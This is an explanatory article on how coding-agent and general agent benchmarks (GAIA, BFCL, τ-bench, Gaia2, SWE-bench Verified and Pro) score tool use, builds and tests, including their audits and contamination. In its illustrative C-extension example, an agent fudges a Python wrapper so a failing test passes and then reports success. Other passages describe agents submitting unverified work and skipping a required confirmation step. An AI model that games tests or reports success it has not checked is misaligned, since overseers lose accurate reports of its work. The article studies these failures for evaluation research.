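# How benchmarks measure coding agents' use of tools, builds and tests, and how they differ from general agent benchmarks

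## What a coding agent coordinates and how a benchmark scores it

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop: it calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. The tools let it edit files, run commands in a terminal, search the web and, in some systems, start other agents. Developers use coding agents to fix bugs, add features, set up unfamiliar projects and deploy finished programs. A benchmark for these agents is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding which attempts succeed, and researchers and companies use the scores to compare systems. In most of these tasks, the agent has to write correct code and also install the right software, build the program, run its tests and interpret the results, in an order that works. How much the score reflects that coordination depends on what the benchmark checks.

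### The loop and the harness

A language model on its own can only generate text from text. The software around it, the harness, supplies the tools, manages the model's input and determines when a run stops. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the phases of one harness. The harness first loads the instructions and tool descriptions, then assembles the conversation so far and sends it to the model. If the model replies with a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again, compacting the conversation whenever it exceeds a set length. If the model gives a final answer, the run ends. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* gives the same stopping rule for Codex, the company's coding agent. The cycle repeats until the model stops calling tools and writes a message to the user, whether or not the work is finished.

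*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. It gives the harness six jobs: presenting observations, managing context, running the control loop, carrying out actions, storing state, and verifying results. A benchmark score measures the model and harness together. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites the Claude Code documentation, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

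Many papers say "scaffold" where others say "harness". According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), some authors use "scaffold" for what developers assemble before a run and "harness" for what executes it, though the distinction is unclear in practice because the harness keeps reassembling the same material during the run. An evaluation harness is different. Anthropic uses that term for the infrastructure that hands out tasks, records the runs and grades them.

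### What there is to coordinate

A repository is the folder that holds a project's source files and the history of changes to them. Most projects need dependencies, which are packages of other people's code, often at particular versions. A build system turns source files into something a computer can run. A test suite is a set of small programs that run the project's code and check that it behaves as the developers expect. Developers often work in a container, an isolated software environment with its own files and programs, so that one project's packages don't interfere with another's. Continuous integration (CI) is a service that automatically builds the project and runs its tests when someone proposes a change.

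Changing one of these parts does not always update the others. Editing a source file can leave the previously built program in place, and adding a line to the list of dependencies installs nothing. Someone then has to rebuild the program or install the dependency at the right time. This work, called orchestration, means ordering the steps of a task across tools and systems, keeping their state consistent, and acting on their feedback.

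Ordinary program logic can do this coordination instead of a model. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) describes a system in which the model writes the translated code, while program logic chooses the tools, their order, the retries and when to stop. *AgentOrch* (2026), a benchmark of 650 business procedures, leaves the coordination to the model. It lists each procedure's requirements out of causal order and provides 64 tools, and the model must infer which calls to make and how they depend on each other. In the loop described above, the coding agent's model also chooses each call and usually when to stop.

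### Five kinds of orchestration failure

An orchestration failure is a failure of this coordination rather than an error in the code the agent writes. The five kinds below are a working list for comparing benchmarks and do not come from an established taxonomy.

Wrong order is the simplest. An agent runs the tests before installing a package they need, or starts a server before creating its database.

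State is stale or mismatched when two parts of the system no longer match, or when the agent has an outdated or mistaken picture of the system. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) annotated 1,794 runs of agents working through a terminal. In one run, the agent tried to move into a repository's folder, but the command failed without printing anything. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong place. The first error message came 21 steps later, when the version-control program Git reported that the folder was not a repository.

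Misread feedback can be harder to spot, because the run may still succeed. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied a real project whose instruction file for agents named a test folder that the developers had since moved. The documented command found no tests, but agents piped its output through a program that shows only the last lines. That program exited normally, so the shell reported success. In 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the outdated file, the agent's first check of its fix tested nothing. The final scores didn't reflect this, because the agents fixed the bug in nearly every run.

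Feedback can also mislead an agent that reads it correctly. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, cites a study by Ge and Zhang of 1,960 open-source Java projects that use CI. Developers reran only 3.2 percent of builds on unchanged code, but about two thirds of those reruns changed the outcome. Developers presumably rerun the builds they already distrust, so the two-thirds rate does not describe builds in general. Still, it means that tests can pass or fail because of the machine that ran them.

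A lost handover occurs when information fails to pass from one agent, session or person to the next. *Loop Engineering* (2026), an account of coordinating coding agents in production, lists "conversation loss" among recurring failures. An agent can lose its private memory when the harness truncates the context or the process restarts. Jarmak describes a hypothetical case in which one agent opens a pull request, a proposed change for others to review, and crashes before recording it. The work still appears unfinished to the scheduler, so it starts a second agent, which opens a duplicate pull request.

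The fifth kind is stopping without checking. A deployment service may return a success code that means only that it has accepted the request, and an agent that stops there does not know whether the new version is running. Jarmak also reports 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run but solved the task in only 44 percent of them. Ordinary coding mistakes account for an unknown part of that gap.

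Zhao and colleagues instead sort errors by cause. Their largest class, acting on an unverified assumption about the task or environment, makes up 30.7 percent of the errors that caused runs to fail. Such an assumption could lead to several of the five kinds of error.

### A correct fix that looks wrong

A made-up example shows how the kinds lead into each other. A Python package's developers have written its `mean` function in C for speed. Python cannot run C source, so the build system compiles it into a binary file, the C extension, which a thin Python wrapper calls. The C code divides the sum by n − 1 instead of n, so the mean of 2, 4 and 6 comes out as 6 instead of 4, and a test fails.

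| Step | Correct order | Faulty run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Install the package, which compiles the C source | Same |
| 2 | Run the test: `mean` returns 6, expected 4 | Same |
| 3 | Change n − 1 to n in the C source | Same |
| 4 | Rebuild the extension | No rebuild |
| 5 | Run the test: the new binary returns 4 and the test passes | Run the test: the old binary still returns 6 and the test fails |
| 6 | Stop and report the fix | Treat the C edit as ineffective; multiply the result by (n − 1)/n in the Python wrapper |
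| 7 | | Run the test: 6 × 2/3 = 4, so it passes; stop and report success |

By step 5 of the faulty run, the fix is already correct, but the test prints the same failure as before. The agent made an ordering error by running the test before rebuilding the package, so the test ran the old binary, and the agent mistook its failure for a failure of the new code. The agent's edit to the wrapper then introduces a new bug. Once someone rebuilds the package, the corrected C code returns 4, the wrapper changes that to about 2.67, and the test fails again.

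Whether an agent must rebuild before its changes take effect depends partly on the build tool. Developers usually install a package they are working on in "editable" mode, so that Python loads the code straight from the project folder. According to setuptools' *Development Mode (a.k.a. “Editable Installs”)*, changes to Python files then take effect at once, but binary extensions may stay as they were at installation. Users of the build tool py-build-cmake must run the install command again after changing any C file. By contrast, meson-python's *Editable installs* describes a mode that recompiles the changed parts when Python first imports the package in a new session. In that mode, a correct fix would pass even if the agent forgot to rebuild.

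Some benchmarks account for build problems in their prompts or failure labels. The task prompt in *GSO* (2025), a benchmark on making software run faster, tells agents that they "may need to rebuild the repo for your changes to take effect". The hint is fair to the agent, but it makes the task a weaker test of whether agents recognize this on their own. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), which gives agents a series of instructions on the same project, uses the failure label "environment mismanagement" to cover programs that no longer build and generated files that are out of date.

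### Four ways of scoring a run

Most benchmarks use a verifier, a program that determines whether a finished run counts as a success. The simplest verifiers compare the agent's final reply with a stored answer, as in GAIA and other general tests of tool use.

Other benchmarks run hidden tests on the code the agent leaves behind. SWE-bench and its successors do this, asking agents to repair a repository that already runs. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the correct change and must pass after it, while pass-to-pass tests pass before the change and must still pass afterwards. The resolve rate is the share of tasks on which a run passes all of these tests.

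Final-state scoring checks the files, services or database at the end of the run, regardless of how the agent produced that state. In Anthropic's example, an agent that reports having booked a flight is scored on whether the reservation exists in the database.

The fourth method labels the errors in the trajectory, the full record of the model's messages, tool calls and tool outputs. This takes far more labour. Zhao and colleagues had a model draft the labels, and two people then reviewed all 1,184 failed runs.

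These methods can give different results for the same run. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked tasks involving web services. To pass, a run had to leave the right state and return the right answer. In the main analysis of the 20-task chains, 219 runs failed. Of these, 169 passed every state check and failed only because the answer was wrong, so a benchmark that checked only state would have counted them as successes. Two of the nine simulated environments produced 167 of these cases.

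In the C example, the result depends on whether the verifier rebuilds the package before testing. If it does, the run with the altered wrapper fails and gets the same zero as a run in which the agent never found the bug. If the verifier reuses the container as the agent left it, the run passes. The results are reversed for an agent that made the right C edit, saw the test fail and gave up, which passes only if the verifier rebuilds. The skipped rebuild is recorded only in the trajectory.

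### How errors add up over a long run

Small error rates matter because runs are long. If a task needs N steps, each succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, then the chance that all of them succeed is p to the power N. With p = 0.98 and N = 20:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

An agent that gets 98 percent of its steps right would complete two thirds of such tasks. If the tasks took 50 steps, it would complete about 36 percent.

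The calculation assumes that steps fail independently, which they often do not. Suppose all 20 steps depend on one fact, such as whether the agent is in the right folder, and the agent has a 2 percent chance of getting it wrong. The steps then succeed or fail together, and the chance of success is 98 percent. Wan and colleagues tested the independence assumption by multiplying together the rates at which models passed each task alone and comparing the product with the results on whole chains. The prediction was almost exact for chains of two. For chains of 20, the predicted pass rate was 41 percent and the actual rate was 74 percent. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not recheck every intermediate task. The other likely reason is that a model that handles the early tasks in an environment tends to handle the later ones too.

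The calculation also assumes that errors are never repaired. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of repair with a simple model. At each step, a run without an error has a 3 percent chance of acquiring one, and a run with an error has a 5 percent chance of failing permanently. Without repair, about 10 percent of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25 percent chance at each step of finding and removing the error, about 60 percent survive. The numbers are invented, but the model shows that two agents with the same error rate can get very different scores.

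Recorded runs support the importance of recovery. Zhao and colleagues found that 71 percent of successful runs contained at least one error that the agent overcame. Visible signs of error appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one of them before the point of no return in 92 percent of successful runs and 37 percent of failed ones. Harder tasks may explain some of that difference, since their error messages may be harder to act on. Responding is also not enough by itself. In 24 percent of failed runs, the agent recognised that something was wrong but spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong cause, much as the agent in the C example did when it turned to the wrapper.

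## GAIA and other general tests of tool use

GAIA is a set of 466 questions for AI assistants that can browse the web, read files and run code. Each question has one short answer, which a verifier compares with the assistant's final reply. None of the questions involves repairing a repository or building a program.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains questions meant to be simple but tedious for people. Most require the agent to find facts in one or more sources and combine or transform them. The question writers had to make sure that the answer did not already appear on the web in plain text. They also recorded the steps and tools they used, and the number of steps and tools determines which of three difficulty levels a question belongs to.

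| Level | Questions | Typical work | People | GPT-4 with plugins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | At most one tool and five steps | 94% | 30% |
| 2 | 245 | Several tools, roughly five to ten steps | 92% | 10% |
| 3 | 75 | Any number of tools and steps | 87% | 0% |
| All | 466 | | 92% | 15% |

The gap between the human score of 92 percent and GPT-4's 15 percent made GAIA well known, but both figures are somewhat generous. Two people tried each new question without seeing the answer, and the human score covers only questions where at least one of them agreed with the question's writer. The researchers chose GPT-4's plugins by hand to suit each question. AutoGPT, an early agent program, let the same model choose its own tools and reached only 14 percent on Level 1 and 0.4 percent on Level 2. The two setups also used different prompts, so tool choice may explain only part of the difference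 in scores.

The verifier allows small differences in format. For a question about a restaurant chain's food sales, it accepts "$89706.00" where the stored answer is "89706.00". Otherwise the answer has to match, and there is no partial credit.

### A question about a clinical trial

One published Level 1 question concerns a clinical trial on the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients, which ran from January to May 2018. It asks how many people actually enrolled, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The question's writer recorded eight steps:

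1. Search Google for "nih".
2. Open the NIH website.
3. Search the site for "h pylori acne".
4. Switch to the results for clinical trials.
5. Open the matching trial.
6. Check that the dates fit.
7. Open the record as a table.
8. Find the actual enrolment, which is 90.

This took eight minutes and one tool, a web browser. An agent could do the same with a search tool and a tool that fetches pages. The eight steps exceed the usual limit for Level 1, but Mialon and colleagues treat that limit only as a guide.

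Step 6 guards against copying the enrolment figure from a different trial on the same bacterium. An agent that didn't check the date could make this mistake even if the page loaded normally.

Harder questions require the agent to combine tools. In one Level 2 question, the agent is given a photograph of a pint of ice cream and must work out how far its butterfat content is from the US federal standard, as Wikipedia reported it in 2020. The agent has to get the figures from the image, find the standard in a 2020 version of the article, and calculate the difference.

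### What the final answer leaves out

None of the eight steps changes the website. GAIA requires no action on a site beyond clicking, so agents never have to upload a file, post a comment or book a meeting. Mialon and colleagues left these actions for later work because testing them on real websites could spam the sites. An agent may save files in its own workspace, but the verifier does not check them.

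In GAIA, agents can repeat a search or visit pages in a different order with little effect on later steps. A coding agent has less freedom, because each edit or installation changes the code or environment it works with next. Order still matters in GAIA when finding one fact depends on knowing another. In one Level 3 question, the agent has to identify a group of astronauts before it can work out which member spent the least time in space.

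The agent also gets little feedback on its mistakes. If it writes a Python script to total a spreadsheet, Python will report a crash but not that the script added up the wrong columns. A coding agent can usually run a compiler and a test suite too, which catch many errors but can also mislead, as the test did in the C example. GAIA is a poor measure of how well an agent interprets compiler and test output.

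GAIA does test whether an agent can recover when a source fails. In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) studied Leni, a commercial agent from the author's own company, on the 165 GAIA questions with public answers. Its planner revised its plan on about 38 percent of tasks, mostly because a source had failed. Finding another way to the answer takes coordination, and an agent that cannot do it will lose points.

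The score does not show why an agent lost those points. It could have misread a page, made an arithmetic error or stopped too early. Correct answers get full credit whether the agent looked them up, remembered them or guessed. GPT-4 without tools solved some questions for which people had browsed the web, mostly because it had memorised facts needed along the way. Mialon and colleagues chose not to grade trajectories because many routes can lead to the same answer. TRAIL, a later collection of annotated runs, labels the errors in some GAIA trajectories.

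### BFCL: checking the calls

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) evaluates the tool calls themselves. In its basic tasks, the model gets a request and descriptions of one or more functions and must write the correct call. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, compare calls by their syntax trees, which represent the structure of code, so the verifier can compare the function's name and arguments without running anything. *Notation Matters* (2026) lists the main variations: single calls, several calls at once, a choice among candidate functions, and requests that none of the functions fits, for which the correct response is to make no call.

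Comparing a model's call with the expected one can locate an error that a final answer would hide, such as a wrong argument, but it tests very little coordination. Suppose a user asks for the tests in a folder called "unit" and the expected call is `run_tests(path="unit")`. A model that writes this call passes even if the project's packages aren't installed, because the benchmark never runs the tests.

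Version 3 of BFCL added conversations in which calls change the state of simulated systems. These include a file system with commands such as `cd` and `mv`, a ticketing system and a social media service, according to *RC-GRPO* (2026), which uses this part of the benchmark for training. If an agent moves a file while in the wrong folder, the file ends up in the wrong place, and the mistake affects later steps. *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (2025) describes 200 such tasks, in which success depends on the final state of the environment and not just on the sequence of calls. The official evaluator also checks the responses, according to *LEAP* (2026).

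The project's page, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists web search, memory and format sensitivity as additions in version 4. A total BFCL score therefore combines tasks that require no coordination with tasks that require a lot of it. Patil and colleagues found that the best models of the time did very well on single-turn calls but struggled with memory and long tasks.

### τ-bench: checking the database and repeating the task

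τ-bench tests customer-service agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer. The agent talks to this customer, follows a written company policy, and uses tools to read and change a database. The verifier then compares the final database with the one correct result, and also checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed. A run must pass both checks.

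In one shop task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. It may read the database any number of times.

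Here the agent's actions persist, so taking steps in the wrong sequence can make a task impossible to finish. Because the exchange tool works only once per order, the agent has to collect all the items before using it. In one failed run, an agent using GPT-4o exchanged the first item straight away, which made the second exchange impossible. In another, a customer wanted a wrong address corrected in every order, and the agent stopped after checking one. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failures that were the agent's fault. About 55 percent involved a wrong argument or wrong information, 25 percent a wrong decision about what to do, and 19 percent a request that the agent completed only in part.

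Other failures leave no trace in the database. The policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before a return. An agent that skips this step can still produce the right database, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that such a run would pass. An agent could also pass after entering a wrong address and correcting it later.

The other innovation is to run each task several times. The measure pass^k, or "pass hat k", estimates the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in c of n recorded attempts, the estimate for that task is

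C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. The benchmark then averages the result over all tasks.

Suppose two agents each try two tasks four times. Agent A succeeds in all four attempts at the first task and two of four at the second. Agent B succeeds in three of four at both. For k = 2, a task's score is the fraction of the six possible pairs of attempts in which both succeeded. A scores 1 on the first task and 1/6 on the second, for an average of about 0.58. B scores 3/6 on both, for an average of 0.50.

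| k | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The agents have the same average success rate, but A can be relied on for one task and B for neither. The more common measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, would favour B, whose pass@2 is 100 percent because any two of its attempts include a success. Pass@k suits programming problems where tests can pick out the attempt that worked, but not customer service, where an agent that has already cancelled a customer's flight can't try again.

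GPT-4o solved about 61 percent of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25 percent. If every task had the same 61 percent chance of success and attempts were independent, pass^8 would be only about 2 percent. The actual figure is higher because the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

These scores are from 2024. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecom domain in which the simulated customer can also use tools, so the agent must coordinate with someone else who is changing the same system. *Relay-Bench* (Swayne, 2026) reports an average of 92.7 percent on τ²-bench for Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which leaves little room to tell leading models apart by their average success.

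### Gaia2: an environment that moves on its own

In GAIA, BFCL and the original τ-bench shop, the database and files change only when the agent acts. But in Gaia2, Meta's successor to GAIA, messages arrive and appointments change during a run even if the agent does nothing, and the clock keeps running while the model generates text. The agent works in a simulated smartphone with 101 tools and 12 apps, such as email, calendar and shopping. *ARE* (2025) introduced Gaia2 and the platform that runs it, and *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account.

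One task is to message several colleagues about who should order a cab, and to order one if nobody replies within three minutes. An agent that responds too slowly can act too late even if its plan is correct. Other scenarios test whether the agent adapts to new events or asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous. People wrote 800 scenarios, and two modified versions of a 160-scenario subset add 320 more, for a total of 1,120. One version adds random tool failures and irrelevant events. The other puts an agent in charge of each app, so the main agent has to delegate by message.

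Gaia2 also replaces the short answer with a check on the agent's writes, meaning every action that changes something. Reads are free, so an agent can explore without penalty. The verifier compares the writes with a list that the scenario's authors prepared, and it applies four conditions:

- The agent used the right tools the right number of times, with the right arguments.
- Actions that depend on others came after them.
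- Actions with a deadline fell within the permitted time.
- No required action is missing.

The verifier accepts independent actions in any order. It requires identifiers to match exactly and uses a language model to judge the wording of free text, such as an email. It matched human labels on 98 percent of 450 runs, compared with 72 percent for a language model judging alone.

The second and third conditions make ordering and timing part of the score. Neither GAIA nor a comparison of final databases scores these directly. The first condition also catches changes that the agent later reverses, because an agent that enters a wrong address and then corrects it has made one write too many.

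The best model in the 2025 tests, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, passed 42 percent of Gaia2. It passed 80 percent of the search scenarios, which are closest to the original GAIA, but only 18 percent of those that required delegation to other agents and none of those with time limits. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the model generated text, its score on the timed scenarios rose to 34 percent, which suggests that slow responses caused about a third of its failures there.

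This way of checking writes would be hard to apply to coding. An agent that sends an email has usually finished that part of the job, whereas a programmer may edit a file ten times, adding temporary print statements and then deleting them. Two good solutions can also involve different edits, so a fixed list of correct writes would reject many good solutions. This is one reason to run tests on the finished code instead. Unlike many coding tasks, Gaia2 also has no build that can go out of date.

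### GAIA scores in 2026

On the official *GAIA Leaderboard*, the top score in July 2026 was 93.4 percent, from a system by CustomGPT.ai that combines several models. It correctly answered nearly 98 percent of Level 1 questions and close to 90 percent of Level 3 questions. In 2023, GPT-4 with plugins answered none of the Level 3 questions correctly. The new system's overall score is slightly higher than the human score from that year. Swayne calls GAIA "informally retired".

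GAIA's leaderboard uses about 300 test questions whose answers are private. The other 165 questions form the validation set, and their answers are public. The maintainers have closed the validation leaderboard because it was "no longer informative", but researchers still use the validation questions. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), for instance, reports results on all 165.

Validation scores are hard to compare over time. Among the 2025 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GAIA Benchmark* page, Claude Opus 4 had the best result, 65 percent. Leni scored 75 percent in spring 2026. The harness accounts for an unknown part of such differences. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three harnesses and found that switching harnesses could change one model's Level 2 accuracy by 28 percentage points. One of the harnesses had different tools, which may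 have contributed to the gap. Starace planned to check the results on the private questions but did not.

Public answers can raise a score if the model saw them in training, which is called contamination, or if the agent finds them on the web during the test. To check for web lookups, Dastidar searched 803 stored runs of Leni for the addresses of pages known to carry GAIA material. Such an address appeared in 25 runs, nearly always in a list of search results rather than as a page the agent had opened. Seven of those runs counted towards the reported score, and all seven were correct. Treating them as failures lowers the score from 75.2 to 70.9 percent.

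Dastidar calls the lower figure a conservative bound, but it accounts only for the addresses on the audit's list. The audit would miss copies of answers elsewhere on the web, and it cannot detect what the underlying models memorised in training. It also showed that the company's earlier figure of 77.6 percent mixed single attempts with the best of several. Counting a question as solved if any run solved it would have given 83 percent.

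Results on other benchmarks also suggest that looking up answers adds a few points to a total score but raises scores more on the affected questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested search agents on six medical benchmarks and found that leaks raised scores by up to 4 percent. Scale Labs' *Search-Time Data Contamination* reports that accuracy on contaminated questions fell by about 15 percent after the researchers blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmark datasets.

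Some researchers try to limit the problem while still using the public questions. *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) adds 378 slightly altered variants of the originals, so that a memorised answer no longer fits. *MCP-Flow* (2025) filters the words "GAIA" and "HuggingFace" out of the agent's searches. This stops the agent from looking for the dataset by name, but searching for a distinctive phrase from a question could still lead to a page with the answer.

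## SWE-bench and its successors: repairing a repository that already runs

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can fix reported problems in real open-source projects, and grades each fix with tests from those projects. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 Python projects on GitHub. Each task is based on an issue, which is a user's post describing a bug or requesting a feature. A developer had already resolved the issue with a pull request that also changed the project's test files. Unlike GAIA, SWE-bench gives an agent code to change and a way to test the change. The project already runs before the agent starts, so the agent has much less to set up than a developer who has just downloaded the code.

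### From an issue to a score

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example of a good task. It comes from SymPy, a Python package for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" because it used a variable before giving it a value. A run on this task goes as follows:

1. The benchmark restores the repository to a fixed commit, a saved version of the code from just before the developer's fix.
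2. The agent receives the issue and the code in a container that already has SymPy's dependencies. It does not see the developer's fix or the new tests.
3. The agent finds the faulty function, edits it and submits a patch, a text file that lists the lines to remove and add.
4. The verifier takes a clean copy of the same commit, adds the tests from the developer's pull request and applies the agent's patch.
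5. The verifier runs the tests. The fail-to-pass test checks that `kernS` now returns 2x/(x − 1) for the text in the issue, and the pass-to-pass tests cover SymPy's existing features.

The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. If F is the set of fail-to-pass tests and P the set of pass-to-pass tests, the result for a task is

resolved = 1 if the patch applies and every test in F ∪ P passes; otherwise 0

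*Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the same condition. A test missing from the output counts as failed, so a patch that crashes the test program halfway scores 0. A patch also scores 0 if it is empty or if it fixes the bug but breaks one unrelated feature.

### What the agent does not have to do

Jimenez and colleagues did much of the coordination themselves before any model saw the tasks. They read each project's installation guides, worked out which Python version and packages it needed, and built an environment by hand for each release. They also wrote programs to read each project's test output.

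| Part of the job | Benchmark's authors, beforehand | Agent, during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Choose the commit | Search for the relevant files and edit them |
| Dependencies and build | Choose versions, install packages, build the project | Usually nothing |
| Tests | Choose the test files and the command, interpret the output | Run existing tests or write new ones, if it wants to |
| Finish | Write the verifier | Decide when the patch is ready |

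Their selection method probably also removed tasks that need a rebuild. To validate a task, they installed the project, ran the new tests, applied the developer's fix and ran the tests again without reinstalling. If the fix changed C code, as in the `mean` example, the old binary would have stayed in place and the test would have failed both times, unless the test command happened to rebuild the package. They would then have dropped the task because it had no fail-to-pass test.

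The agent only has to search, edit and stop, since running tests is optional. The models in the 2023 experiments had no tools. A retrieval program chose some files, and the model wrote a patch in a single reply. Claude 2 did best, resolving about 2 percent of tasks. In 2024, the best open-source harness that OpenAI tried with GPT-4o was Agentless, which locates and repairs the fault in a fixed sequence instead of letting the model choose each step. A system could therefore compete on SWE-bench with the model choosing almost none of the steps. Running tests can help an agent write a better patch, but it doesn't count toward the score.

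Preparing the container is a substantial part of creating a task. *SWE-Factory* (2025) automates it with several cooperating agents. Using GPT-4.1-mini, the system produced valid tasks from 269 of 671 issues, or 40 percent. Prepared environments can also break when they move to different machines. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports results on the 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that Epoch could validate on its own infrastructure.

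### SWE-bench Verified and the first audit

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified with the original SWE-bench team in August 2024 because it suspected that some of the original tasks were impossible. It hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each. They flagged 61 percent of the tasks because their tests might reject valid solutions, and 38 percent because their descriptions were vague. OpenAI dropped every task in which any reviewer found a serious problem and selected 500 from the rest. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 percent on the original benchmark to 33 percent on Verified. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones.

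By February 2026, the best score had reached 80.9 percent, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. The audit covered 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent:

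- In 35.5 percent, the tests required a particular implementation.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not mention.
- The other 5.1 percent had various other problems.

The 59.4 percent applies only to these hard tasks. It represents 82 tasks, or about 16 percent of the full benchmark, so it does not necessarily contradict Epoch AI's earlier description of the error rate as "relatively low". The flaws mattered most for the leading models, because a score of 80.9 percent leaves about 95 tasks unsolved. If most of the 82 flawed tasks were among them, a better model could gain little by writing better code.

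### Contamination

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, had tests that required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

To look for more cases of models having already seen tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in SWE-bench Verified, with up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had the answers, so for the strongest cases a second model checked that it had not given too much away. All three models reproduced details of some fixes. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini recited most of the task's description and the exact change to the code. These examples show that the models had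 seen particular tasks, but OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how many points this added to each model's score.

In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for this kind of effect by comparing tasks from before that year with later ones. Most models did about equally well on both groups, but none resolved more than 5 percent of the tasks in either, so the comparison could hardly have revealed much.

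Contamination can also help a model pass flawed tests. A model that remembers the fix can supply a parameter called `edit_only` and pass, though nothing in the issue would lead an agent to add it. On such tasks, a higher score may reflect better recall rather than better searching, editing or testing. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the second audit

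*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) has larger tasks than SWE-bench. Its reference solutions change 107 lines across four files on average, compared with 33 lines and fewer than two files in SWE-bench. It contains 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, and 731 of the tasks are public. To limit contamination, the researchers chose public projects whose licences might discourage companies from training on them, and bought private code from start-ups. Agentless did poorly on SWE-Bench Pro because it had difficulty editing several files.

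SWE-bench Pro's preparation is even more thorough than SWE-bench's. Professional engineers built each container and refined it until the project and its tests ran. They then ran the tests several times on the reference solution and dropped tasks with inconsistent results. People also rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements, along with the names of any functions that the hidden tests would call. GPT-5 resolved 25.9 percent of tasks with these additions and 8.4 percent without them. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to tests that reject valid solutions when the agent has to guess the names.

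Scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Deng and colleagues report the same 23.3 percent for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, limited to 50 turns and $2 per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9 percent under those limits and 41.8 percent in the main results, for which they mention no cost limit. Part of the rise may therefore come from larger budgets rather than better models.

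In July 2026, OpenAI published its audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as possibly broken, and these went through two reviews. In one, agents investigated each flagged task in its own repository and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27 percent of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34 percent. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation. The 445 tasks that passed the filter did not get the same scrutiny, so the true share could be higher.

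*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) criticises OpenAI for not publishing its verdict on each task in either audit. Without those verdicts, other researchers cannot recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks.

### How a flawed task distorts the score

The July audit sorted the problems into four main kinds, three of which can make a good run look like a failure.

Overly strict tests check for details that the prompt doesn't specify. In a Verified task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, the issue is a request to show type information in diagrams. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears in the developer's fix but not in the issue. An agent that writes an equally good function under another name gets an import error and a score of 0. Jimenez and colleagues tried to filter out such tasks by looking for import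 errors before the fix was applied, but evidently missed this one.

Underspecified prompts leave out behaviour that the tests require. A SymPy pull request fixed three issues in one function, but the SWE-bench Verified task made from it describes only one of them. Agents often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two. Someone who saw only the score might think the agent had stopped early.

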